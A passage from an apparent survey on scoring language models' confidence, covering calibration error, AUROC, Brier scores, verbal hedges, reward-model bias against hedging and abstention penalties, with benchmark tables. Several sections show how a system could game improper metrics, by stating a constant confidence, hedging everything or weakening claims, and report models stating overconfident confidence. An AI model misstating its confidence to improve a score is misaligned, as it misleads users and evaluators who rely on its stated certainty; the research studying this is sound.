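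ECE is improper, meaning that a system can sometimes improve its score by misstating its confidence. It can get an ECE close to 0 by stating its overall success rate every time, whatever it knows about the individual claims. It can also offset earlier overconfidence by understating its confidence later. Suppose a system has stated 0.9 for ten claims, of which seven were true, and now meets twenty true claims that it is certain of. If it states 1 for these, its ECE over all thirty is 0.067. If it states 0.9 instead, 27 of the 30 claims at 0.9 are true and its ECE drops to 0, though its Brier score is worse than if it had stated 1.

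### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The measure most often reported with ECE is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Bani-Harouni and colleagues reported it. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. In the example with a base rate of 0.5, the system that always states 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.5. The other two both have 0.80, because correcting 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 leaves the order of the claims unchanged.

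The model in the conjecture study had an AUROC of 0.714, despite being very poorly calibrated. It solved three of the nine conjectures that it rated at 0.8 or above, and only six of the other 78, so its ratings could help a mathematician with limited time.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. A system that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, but a user who sees a single answer at 0.98 cannot tell that it is wrong. AUROC is also unstable when there are few right answers. In another version of the conjecture analysis, with 92 conjectures, counting 11 as solved rather than 9 lowered the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.660.

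*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) shows why a scorer should report both ECE and AUROC. The paper compares several ways of obtaining confidences from Qwen3-32B, an open language model, on four classification tasks. When the model simply stated its confidence, the average ECE was 0.235 and the AUROC was 0.661. Random numbers had an AUROC of 0.482, as expected, but their ECE was 0.223, slightly better than that of the model's own statements.

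Another problem is that models use very few distinct numbers to state their confidence. On SST-2, a set of sentences to classify as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidences, and it gave exactly 95 percent for more than half of its answers. This leaves a user few choices of cutoff for discarding low-confidence answers. One cutoff discarded the least confident 23.6 percent of the answers and left 97.9 percent accuracy among the rest. The next available cutoff discarded 39.7 percent.

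Having only a few distinct confidence values can also distort ranking measures. One such measure is the area under a curve that plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share discarded. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the scorer has discarded every answer, so joining the few real points with straight lines credits a method with gains that no actual cutoff delivers. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested a method that asks the model four times and uses the rate of agreement as its confidence. It ranked first of five methods, at 0.808, with straight lines, but last, at 0.683, with steps, which represent the cutoffs that exist.

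A proposed partial remedy works for models that expose the probabilities of the digits they might write. Averaging over those digits, instead of using only the written "95", gave at least 630 distinct confidences on each task. On SST-2, a user could then reach 98 percent accuracy by discarding 28.1 percent of the answers. The average ECE hardly changed, at 0.234, so the method made finer distinctions between answers without improving calibration much.

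### Results for recent systems

ConfidenceBench, a test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 200 private multiple-choice questions in four categories: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recall of a specific word from a well-known text, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated the probability, from 0 to 100, that each answer was right. One human volunteer had a minute per question and access to the internet.

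Because each model chooses its own answers, the base rate is that model's accuracy, so the base-rate uncertainty differs between models. This uncertainty equals the Brier score a model would get by always stating its accuracy as its confidence. The table lists this figure alongside selected results.

| | Accuracy | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.182 | 0.103 | 0.069 |
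| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.143 | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.208 | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.190 | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.207 | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.247 | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini got more answers right and Claude gained more from varying its confidence. Compared with stating the same confidence every time, varying it improved Claude's score by 0.079 and Gemini's by 0.040. It improved the volunteer's score by 0.103, more than any model's. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored just as well by stating 69 percent every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better by always stating 55 percent.

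The differences in ECE at the top of the table are too small to rank those systems. With 200 answers spread evenly over ten bands, even a perfectly calibrated system would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance. Confidences that cluster near certainty produce less noise, but probably still enough that 0.053 and 0.069 are not clearly different. Flash-Lite's ECE of 0.344 is far too large to be due to chance.

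Calibration errors are larger on harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced 2,500 expert-level questions on which the leading models of the time had low accuracy and poor calibration. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. On the same bands, it is never smaller than ECE. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives the results for several models in February 2026. The last column below shows the error each model would have had if it had always claimed complete certainty, which equals the share of questions it got wrong.

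| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83% | 94% |

Errors above 80 percent were normal when the exam first appeared, but the lower figures since then don't necessarily show that models have become better at expressing confidence. If a model always states 90 percent confidence, its error falls from 85 to 40 points when its accuracy rises from 5 to 50 percent. Gemini's error of 50 was close to what it would have been if the model had always claimed certainty, while Claude and GPT-5 Pro did clearly better than constant certainty would have.

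By November 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard had answered 54.8 percent of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 39 percent. The next two had nearly equal accuracy, 46.5 and 46.4 percent, but calibration errors of 20 and 51 percent, so accuracy cannot explain the difference. The model with the 20 percent error had an average confidence of at most about 67 percent, so some developers have evidently done more than others to train their models to limit their confidence on hard questions.

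These errors probably exaggerate how overconfident the models are in ordinary use. A question could enter the exam only if several leading models had failed to answer it correctly, which favours questions on which a model is confident and wrong.

A model's calibration also depends on the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 percent in a question-answering test and was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was only 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy, while an older model, Llama 4 Maverick, was overconfident by 29 points. Comparing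 averages is a lenient test, however, because it amounts to an ECE with a single band, in which overconfidence about some portraits can cancel underconfidence about others.

Forecasting allows cleaner comparisons because the events fix the base rate, so it is the same for every system. In Turtel and colleagues' test, every version of GPT-OSS-120B had a better Brier score than always forecasting the base rate would have. Forecasts about science can be badly calibrated, though. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on future scientific advances. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had ECEs of 0.033 and 0.022, while all the other models had ECEs of 0.2 or more. When the models judged whether an advance was feasible, all of them were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.16 to 0.31.

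### How the measuring procedure changes the result

When a model refuses to answer, there is no confidence to score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat each refusal or unreadable response as a random answer with 25 percent confidence, because excluding refusals would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. But a random answer to a four-choice question is right a quarter of the time, so each refusal counts, on average, as perfectly calibrated. Each refusal also receives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, so refusals pull a model's average toward 0.1875, whether its other answers score better or worse than that.

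Reading refusals as 25 percent confidence matters most for GPT-5 Nano, which gave no usable answer 18.7 percent of the time. Most refusals on the word-recall questions were about copyright, not uncertainty, so this reading misrepresents the model. The sample sizes in the results table also exclude refusals, so it is unclear whether the averages include them.

Scale Labs does not state how it counts refusals on Humanity's Last Exam. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9 percent of the exam's questions and still scored 53 percent. If a grader marked those refusals wrong and recorded their missing confidence as 100 percent, the refusals alone would add 9 percentage points to the gap between average confidence and accuracy, while excluding them would add nothing. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures cut the same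 model's accuracy from 93 to 56 percent.

Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised faulty questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam and retested the models. On the revised items, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19 to 49 percent and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45 percent. Over the whole exam, its calibration error fell from 56 to 49 percent. The corrections removed some of the apparent overconfidence, but much of it remained.

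The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice between two methods. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared the confidence a model states with its token confidence, the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. They tested all 20 combinations of five small open models and four question sets. They kept the answers and stated confidences fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured token confidence. That text was either the bare question or the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability.

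With the bare question, the average token confidence was 0.149, usually below the model's accuracy. With the original prompt, it was 0.732, above the accuracy in all 20 combinations. The average ECE was nearly the same, 0.309 and 0.308, because overconfidence had replaced underconfidence. The AUROC of token confidence rose from 0.568 to 0.757, above the 0.702 for stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the prompt reversed whether token or stated confidence had the lower ECE. Earlier studies differ on which is better calibrated, and differences in prompting may be part of the reason.

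Kim and Kang discarded responses from which they could not extract both an answer and a probability. In the worst case, this removed about 10 percent of one model's responses. The discarded responses were not a random sample, because often a long answer had reached the length limit before the model stated its probability.

Kim and Kang also gave the models ready-made answers to rate. On average, the models gave correct answers only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong ones. On TriviaQA, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with another raised the stated confidence by 0.114. If developers use a confidence threshold to decide when a system should answer, Kim and Kang advise setting it under the same prompt that the system will use in practice.

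## Confidence expressed in words

Every scoring rule described so far needs a number, but language models often express confidence with hedges such as "probably" or "I think". To score "The drug probably halves hospital admissions", an evaluator has to decide which claim "probably" applies to, what probability it conveys, and to whom.

### What "probably" covers and conveys

Suppose a system says, "The drug probably halves admissions and has no serious side effects," and the trial shows that admissions halved but some patients' livers failed. If "probably" conveys a probability of 0.7 and a plain assertion conveys 1, the Brier score depends on how much of the sentence "probably" covers. If it covers the whole sentence as one claim, the score is 0.49. If it covers each half separately, the scores are 0.09 and 0.49, an average of 0.29. If it covers only the first half, the second half is a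 false plain assertion, which scores 1, and the average is 0.545.

Reading a plain assertion as near certainty is a common convention. For example, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to rate how confident a sentence sounds, and instructs them to rate unhedged sentences near 100 percent.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that didn't specify what they referred to, such as a question about the right dose that doesn't name the drug. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers stated an assumption or pointed out the gap. A hedge in an answer to the dose question could express doubt about the dose or about which drug the user meant.

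Intelligence analysts have long faced the problem of what probability a hedge conveys. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst who had worked on it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. In a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, he proposed fixed meanings, with "probable" at 75 percent, give or take about 12 percentage points.

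Other organisations later set their own scales, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and NATO. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares these three scales. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) use a fourth, based on studies of how people interpret words that express confidence.

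| Scale | "Likely" | "Very likely" |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 66–100% | 90–100% |
| EFSA | 66–90% | 90–95% |
| NATO | 60–90% | over 90% ("highly likely") |
| Eikema and colleagues | 55–70% | 80–90% |

A system that says "likely" at a credence of 0.6 is using the word correctly on the last scale and exaggerating on the IPCC's.

Readers often don't follow a published scale. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people's interpretations of the IPCC's terms agreed poorly with the IPCC's table, and that showing them the table helped only slightly. Readers also took terms for high probabilities as lower than intended and terms for low probabilities as higher. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that people often ignore such scales even when they accompany the text.

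European drug leaflets call a side effect "rare" when it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that on average people took "rare" to mean a 10 percent risk, at least a hundred times too high.

According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews found that each person interprets a word like "likely" fairly consistently, but one person may take it to mean at least 50 percent and another at least 75 percent. Other studies dispute that individuals are this consistent, because their interpretations shift with context, including how common the event seems.

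### Scoring a hedge as a spread of readings

Yeh and colleagues therefore represent a hedge by a distribution of readings instead of a single number. If p is one reader's reading and y is the truth (1 or 0), the average Brier score over all readers is

average of (p − y)² = (mean reading − y)² + variance of the readings.

This holds because each reading is the mean plus a deviation, and the deviations average to zero, so only their squares add to the score. If readers take "probably" as 0.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score is (0.7 − y)² + 0.01, which is 0.10 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false. A system that wrote "70 percent" would score 0.09 or 0.49, so the ambiguity adds 0.01 either way.

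When a system with credence c uses a hedge, readers may interpret it as a range of probabilities, with mean m and standard deviation s. The system's expected penalty is then (m − c)² + s² higher than the minimum its uncertainty makes unavoidable. A standard deviation of 0.1 adds as much to the penalty as misstating the credence by 0.1, so the hedge with the most accurate average is not always the best one. At a credence of 0.7, a phrase that averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2 adds 0.04, while a phrase that averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds only 0.02.

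Yeh and colleagues object that this score does not capture surprise. They argue that an error should count for more if all readers agree that a system sounded sure than if they disagree about its tone. They fit a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, to the readings. The sum α + β measures how closely readers agree. Their "faithfulness divergence" multiplies that sum by how far the curve would shift (its Kullback–Leibler divergence) after one observation of the truth.

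For "probably" with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.1, the curve is Beta(14, 6), and the divergence for a false claim is about 1.12. If readers disagreed so widely that the curve was Beta(0.7, 0.3), with the same mean, the divergence would fall to 0.61, while the average Brier score would rise from 0.50 to 0.595. Disagreement also lowers the divergence for a true claim, from 0.21 to 0.14. A system trained on this measure could therefore improve its score by choosing words that readers interpret very differently. Yeh and colleagues say that the measure is a diagnostic, not a proper scoring rule or a training objective.

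They mainly propose correcting hedges after a model has answered. They estimate the model's confidence, for example from how often 20 sampled answers agree, and adjust that figure to match the model's past success rate. They then look up the hedges whose distribution of readings is closest to the adjusted figure and have a language model rewrite the answer with them.

They tested five open models on three question sets, using 30 percent of each set to fit the adjustment. With agreement between samples as the signal, calibration error in the rewritten answers fell by 50 percent on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), 59 percent on SQuAD 2.0 (a reading test) and 45 percent on TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions). An adjustment fitted on one set also reduced the error on the others, by 30 to 62 percent.

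However, the readers in this experiment were three small language models that both rated the hedges for the lookup table and graded the rewritten answers, so some of the improvement may reflect how those models read hedges. Their ratings correlated well (0.85) with human ratings from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), but their prompt contained human ratings from the same source, so the check was not independent.

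### Matching the facts or matching the model

A hedge can be accurate in two ways. It is calibrated if claims with that hedge turn out true as often as the hedge suggests. It is faithful if it matches the system's own internal confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. (Yeh and colleagues' "faithfulness" is a third idea, since it compares readers' expectations with the truth.)

Eikema and colleagues measure a model's internal confidence in an answer by asking the same question repeatedly and calculating the share of its answers that do not contradict the one being tested. They define a hedge's decisiveness as the probability it conveys. An answer's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and internal confidence across its claims, so scoring it requires no answer key.

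The two standards conflict whenever a model is consistently wrong. For example, a model might answer each of 100 questions the same way every time it is asked, so its internal confidence is 1, but get only 70 of them right.

| Hedge on every answer | Faithfulness | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" (read as 1) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "Probably" (read as 0.7) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |

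Wording that faithfully reports a model's internal confidence is calibrated only if that confidence is itself calibrated. Improving faithfulness therefore cannot correct a misconception that the model repeats every time, even though a doctor reading the answer would be better off with "probably". Repeated sampling is also an imperfect way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim. A claim as vague as "the drug may affect some patients" would get an internal confidence near 1 because it contradicts almost none of the sampled answers.

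Faithfulness is still useful because it isolates the gap between the confidence a model's answers show and the confidence it expresses to the user. To reduce that gap, Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training question, added a hedge to each answer to match how well it agreed with the others, and trained the model on the results. They scored three models by sorting answers into ten bands of internal confidence and averaging faithfulness across the bands with equal weight. The models scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training, and 0.55 to 0.59 when the prompt asked for hedges. Training with hedges written into the sentences raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79. For the one model they tested on three question sets, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

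A model that always sounded certain would score 0.5 on this measure, because its faithfulness in each band would equal its internal confidence. A model that attached "possibly", read as 0.5, to every answer would score about 0.75, because the gap between its expressed and internal confidence would average 0.25 over the ten bands. The trained models' scores are therefore less impressive than a comparison with 0.5 suggests. The training does seem to produce varied hedges, but some are odd. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, one model answered that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley, which faithfully expresses low confidence in a guess but sounds like a denial.

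All this assumes that hedges mean what human readers take them to mean. If a model instead used "perhaps" in its own consistent way, a user could learn to translate it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, they calculated the average internal confidence behind each hedge, then measured how far that average was from the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. They also scored how consistently each model ranked its hedges across datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They counted plain assertion as a hedge, but repeated the ranking without it for some models.

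| | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank agreement | Without plain assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

A user could learn what a model's hedges mean on one kind of task, but those meanings would be less reliable on another. Most of the stable ranking came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. A low error can also be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error on other datasets was only 0.12, but its average confidence was nearly the same whichever hedge it used, so the choice of hedge gave a user little information.

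Prompts can improve faithfulness as human readers would judge it. *MetaFaith* (2025) does this with prompts that, for instance, tell a model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. But when Liu and Cohan used such a prompt on four models, the average confidences behind different hedges became more similar in all four. The prompt evidently did not lead the models to distinguish levels of confidence more finely in their own use of hedges.

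### Putting known probabilities into words

A model's internal confidence is hard to measure, so a cleaner test is to give the model a known probability to describe. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates for events such as floods and cancer. Each model chose one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The score, from 0 to 1, depended on whether stronger terms went with higher values, with a penalty for terms the model never used.

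OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its terms were on average within 0.08 of the midpoints of expert scales such as the IPCC's. On certainty it scored only 0.37, and no model exceeded 0.40. Like the other models, it mostly chose moderate terms such as "somewhat certain". Stating the summary statistics in the prompt did not help, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

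The certainty result is weaker evidence than the likelihood result. The estimates in every set were fairly close together, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 at most, so calling them all "somewhat certain" was not absurd. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored certainty by the variance of the estimates instead of the concentration parameter that generated them, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its likelihood score. A doctor who needs to know both how likely a side effect is and how certain that estimate is should probably ask for the certainty as a number too.

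### Rewards that discourage hedging

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that learns from people's preferences to rate answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a good reward model should rate a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. The Brier score, where lower is better, gives the same order. If a hedge conveys 70% confidence, the four answers score 0, 0.09, 0.49 and 1. This order alone does not guarantee honest hedging, because absolute error, an improper score, also produces it. But if a reward model rates plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, the language model has no reason to hedge, because plain assertion earns more whether the answer is right or wrong.

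Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on four question sets by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. When only the right answer had this hedge, the models' accuracy at preferring it fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9 to 31 points.

One of the five, Skywork-Llama-8B, led a public leaderboard for reward models. On school mathematics questions, it scored a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without one in only 0.7 percent of cases. It scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one just 26.5 percent of the time.

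To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues found the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for hedged and plain answers, and removed that component before the model calculated the reward. The average penalty for hedging a right answer fell to less than 2 points in every model, and in two models it became a small advantage. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1 percent.

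The corrected models favoured hedges selectively. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of a right answer 65 percent of the time when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, but 34 percent of the time when it had not. Before the correction, it preferred the plain version at least 98 percent of the time in both cases.

Fein and colleagues did not study how much of the bias passes into language models during training, but what users see is at least consistent with some of it doing so. *Wrong with Confidence* found that 75.3 percent of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time and unhedged answers 40.2 percent, so hedges gave a little information about whether an answer was wrong. A forecaster who knew only the overall error rate would have a Brier score of about 0.247, and also knowing which answers were hedged would lower it only to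 about 0.239.

### Long answers and blanket hedges

A report on a drug might open with a single hedge, such as "This summary is probably accurate," and then make ten claims. Suppose the claims are independent and "probably" means a credence of 0.7. If that is the credence that all ten claims are true, each claim needs a credence of about 0.965. If it is the credence for each claim, the chance that all ten are true is less than 3 percent. The scorer has to choose a reading, and the second is usually easier to use because it gives every claim a number.

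Another solution is to have the model express its confidence in each claim. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes two such approaches. Band and colleagues train models to write long answers whose hedges help readers make decisions, and a system called LoVeC adds a confidence score to each statement. According to the paper, a model can get a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if it never omits claims it has low confidence in.

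Scoring claims separately ignores the connections between them. If a report says that a trial was large and that its results are therefore reliable, an error in the first claim weakens the second. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists confidence in interdependent claims as an open problem.

One objection to scoring hedges is that a system could avoid penalties by hedging everything, and some measures do allow this. One test in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) checks whether a model states controversial claims with no hedging words, so a model that began every sentence with "I think" would pass. Blanket hedging also does well on Eikema and colleagues' faithfulness measure, where always saying "possibly" scores 0.75, and it can achieve a calibration error of zero.

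A proper scoring rule penalizes a system for hedging every claim equally, because a constant hedge has no resolution, meaning it does not separate true claims from false ones. Suppose seven of a report's ten claims are true. A system that says "probably" of each, read as 0.7, has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A second system says "almost certainly" (0.95) of five claims, all true, and "possibly" (0.4) of the other five, two of which are true. Its Brier score is 0.121, and the reader can use its hedges to decide which claims to check.

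A vague hedge does not improve a system's score if the scorer averages over all the probabilities that readers assign to the phrase. If those probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their mean is 0.5 and their variance is 0.083, so the average Brier score is 0.333 whether the claim is true or false. That is worse than the 0.25 the system would get for saying "50 percent".

A system can still avoid a low score by weakening the claim itself. "The drug may reduce admissions" could express low confidence that the drug reduces admissions, or full confidence that a reduction is possible. The second reading is almost sure to score well. A scorer can prevent this by fixing the list of claims in advance and judging what probability each answer conveys for every claim on it.

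## Declining to answer and answering with a range

An unsure system can also decline to answer. Declining provides no credence to grade, so the scorer has to choose a score for it relative to the scores for right and wrong answers. That choice determines how sure a system must be for answering to have a higher expected score than declining.

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a system's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A model with no information about a person's birthday still earns an average of 1/365 of a point by naming a date.

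*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring helps explain why models state plausible falsehoods. The argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has rarely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

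Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers compare their models on tests that mostly give no credit for it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave none. The tenth, WildBench, may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues conclude that new hallucination tests will achieve little until the main leaderboards change their scoring.

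The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it does not prove that scoring causes the falsehoods. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating their effects empirically. Developers can also train a model on a different reward from the one a leaderboard uses, so the argument depends on how closely they follow the leaderboards' scoring in training.

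*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper of the same name, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. Abstaining helps only if a model is uncertain when it is wrong, so no reward for abstaining will stop a model from repeating a misconception that it holds with full confidence.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy". It puts a biography with one wrong date in the same category as a wholly invented one, and it has no category for hedges or requests for clarification.

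### The penalty that sets a threshold

The usual repair is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c and an abstention earns 0, a system with credence p in its answer expects

p − (1 − p)c

from answering. This is positive only when p is above c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, the scorer sets c/(1 + c) equal to t, which gives

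c = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 sets the threshold at two thirds.)

Some school exams have long used such penalties. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. This set the threshold at 0.2, the chance of a blind guess being right, so blind guessing gained nothing on average, but guessing after ruling out one option raised the expected score.

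Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in the prompt. A single model can then do best under every penalty by adjusting how often it answers, an ability they call behavioural calibration. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will do best under one penalty and a bold model under another.

In November 2025, the firm Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a leaderboard that penalises errors. Its index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so answering improves a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above a threshold of 0.5. At launch, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above 0. Those below 0 would have done better by declining every question, which gives a score of 0.

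Giving credit for abstentions does not always encourage them. *VB* (2026), a test of what is visible in images, gives an abstention 0.25 points, a right answer its stated confidence and a wrong answer 0. This rule does not penalize confidence in wrong answers, so a system does best to claim certainty every time it answers. The questions have two possible answers, so if one of them is always right, the more likely one has at least a 0.5 chance. Choosing it with full confidence would earn at least 0.5 points on average, so a system maximizing its expected score would never abstain.

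*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting three figures together: the points earned under a penalty, the abstention rate, and a strictly proper score for the confidence of the answers given. A system can get a good confidence score by answering only easy questions, and readers could see from its abstention rate that it declined the rest.

### From thresholds to a scoring rule

The Brier score can be built from threshold penalties. Multiplying all the scores by 1 − t doesn't change when answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. A right answer then scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t, and an abstention 0. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for answering is y − t.

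Suppose the system states a confidence q, and a program answers on its behalf whenever q is at least t. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average payoff is the integral of y − t from 0 to q, because the system earns nothing at higher thresholds:

q·y − q²/2.

Twice the average payoff is 2q·y − q², which equals y − (q − y)² because y² = y. This is Damani and colleagues' joint reward for an answer and its confidence.

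The derivation also shows why a system minimizes its expected loss by stating its real credence. If its real credence is 0.7 and it states 0.9, the program will answer at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, where abstaining would have been better. The expected loss at each threshold t is t − 0.7, which integrates to 0.02 over that range. If the system states 0.5 instead, the program declines at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, where answering would have been better, and the total expected loss is again 0.02. In general, the loss is half the squared difference between the stated and real credences, (q − p)²/2.

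Thresholds need not be equally likely. Citing earlier statisticians, Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold scores. The weight on each threshold determines how heavily the rule penalizes errors near that credence.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) average the original payoffs in *BAS* without multiplying them by 1 − t. This gives more weight to high thresholds, where wrong answers are penalized more heavily. The resulting Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and higher scores are better. The formula is the same as Tan and colleagues' safe reward with unlimited penalties. An honest system's expected score is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

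A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.99 scores −3.6, which cancels more than three right answers at the same confidence. A system that never expresses any confidence scores 0. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues tested 12 models on three sets of questions. All 12 scored below 0 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table gives the scores for five of the models.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | BAS |
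|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | 0.527 | −0.48 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% | 0.585 | −0.66 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | −1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | −2.97 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 0.842 | −3.86 |

Llama and Mistral have nearly the same accuracy and calibration error, but Llama made more of its mistakes at near certainty. Someone who used Llama's confidence to decide when to trust its answers would have lost much more at high thresholds than someone who did the same with Mistral. As with the log score, a single error at near certainty can dominate the average.

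Recalibration on past results raised Llama's score from −2.97 to 0.02. But a model that was right 19.4 percent of the time could have scored about 0.02 by stating a confidence of 0.194 for every answer. Recalibration removed the overconfidence, but the adjusted confidence did very little to show which answers to trust. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all 12 scored between 0.39 and 0.76.

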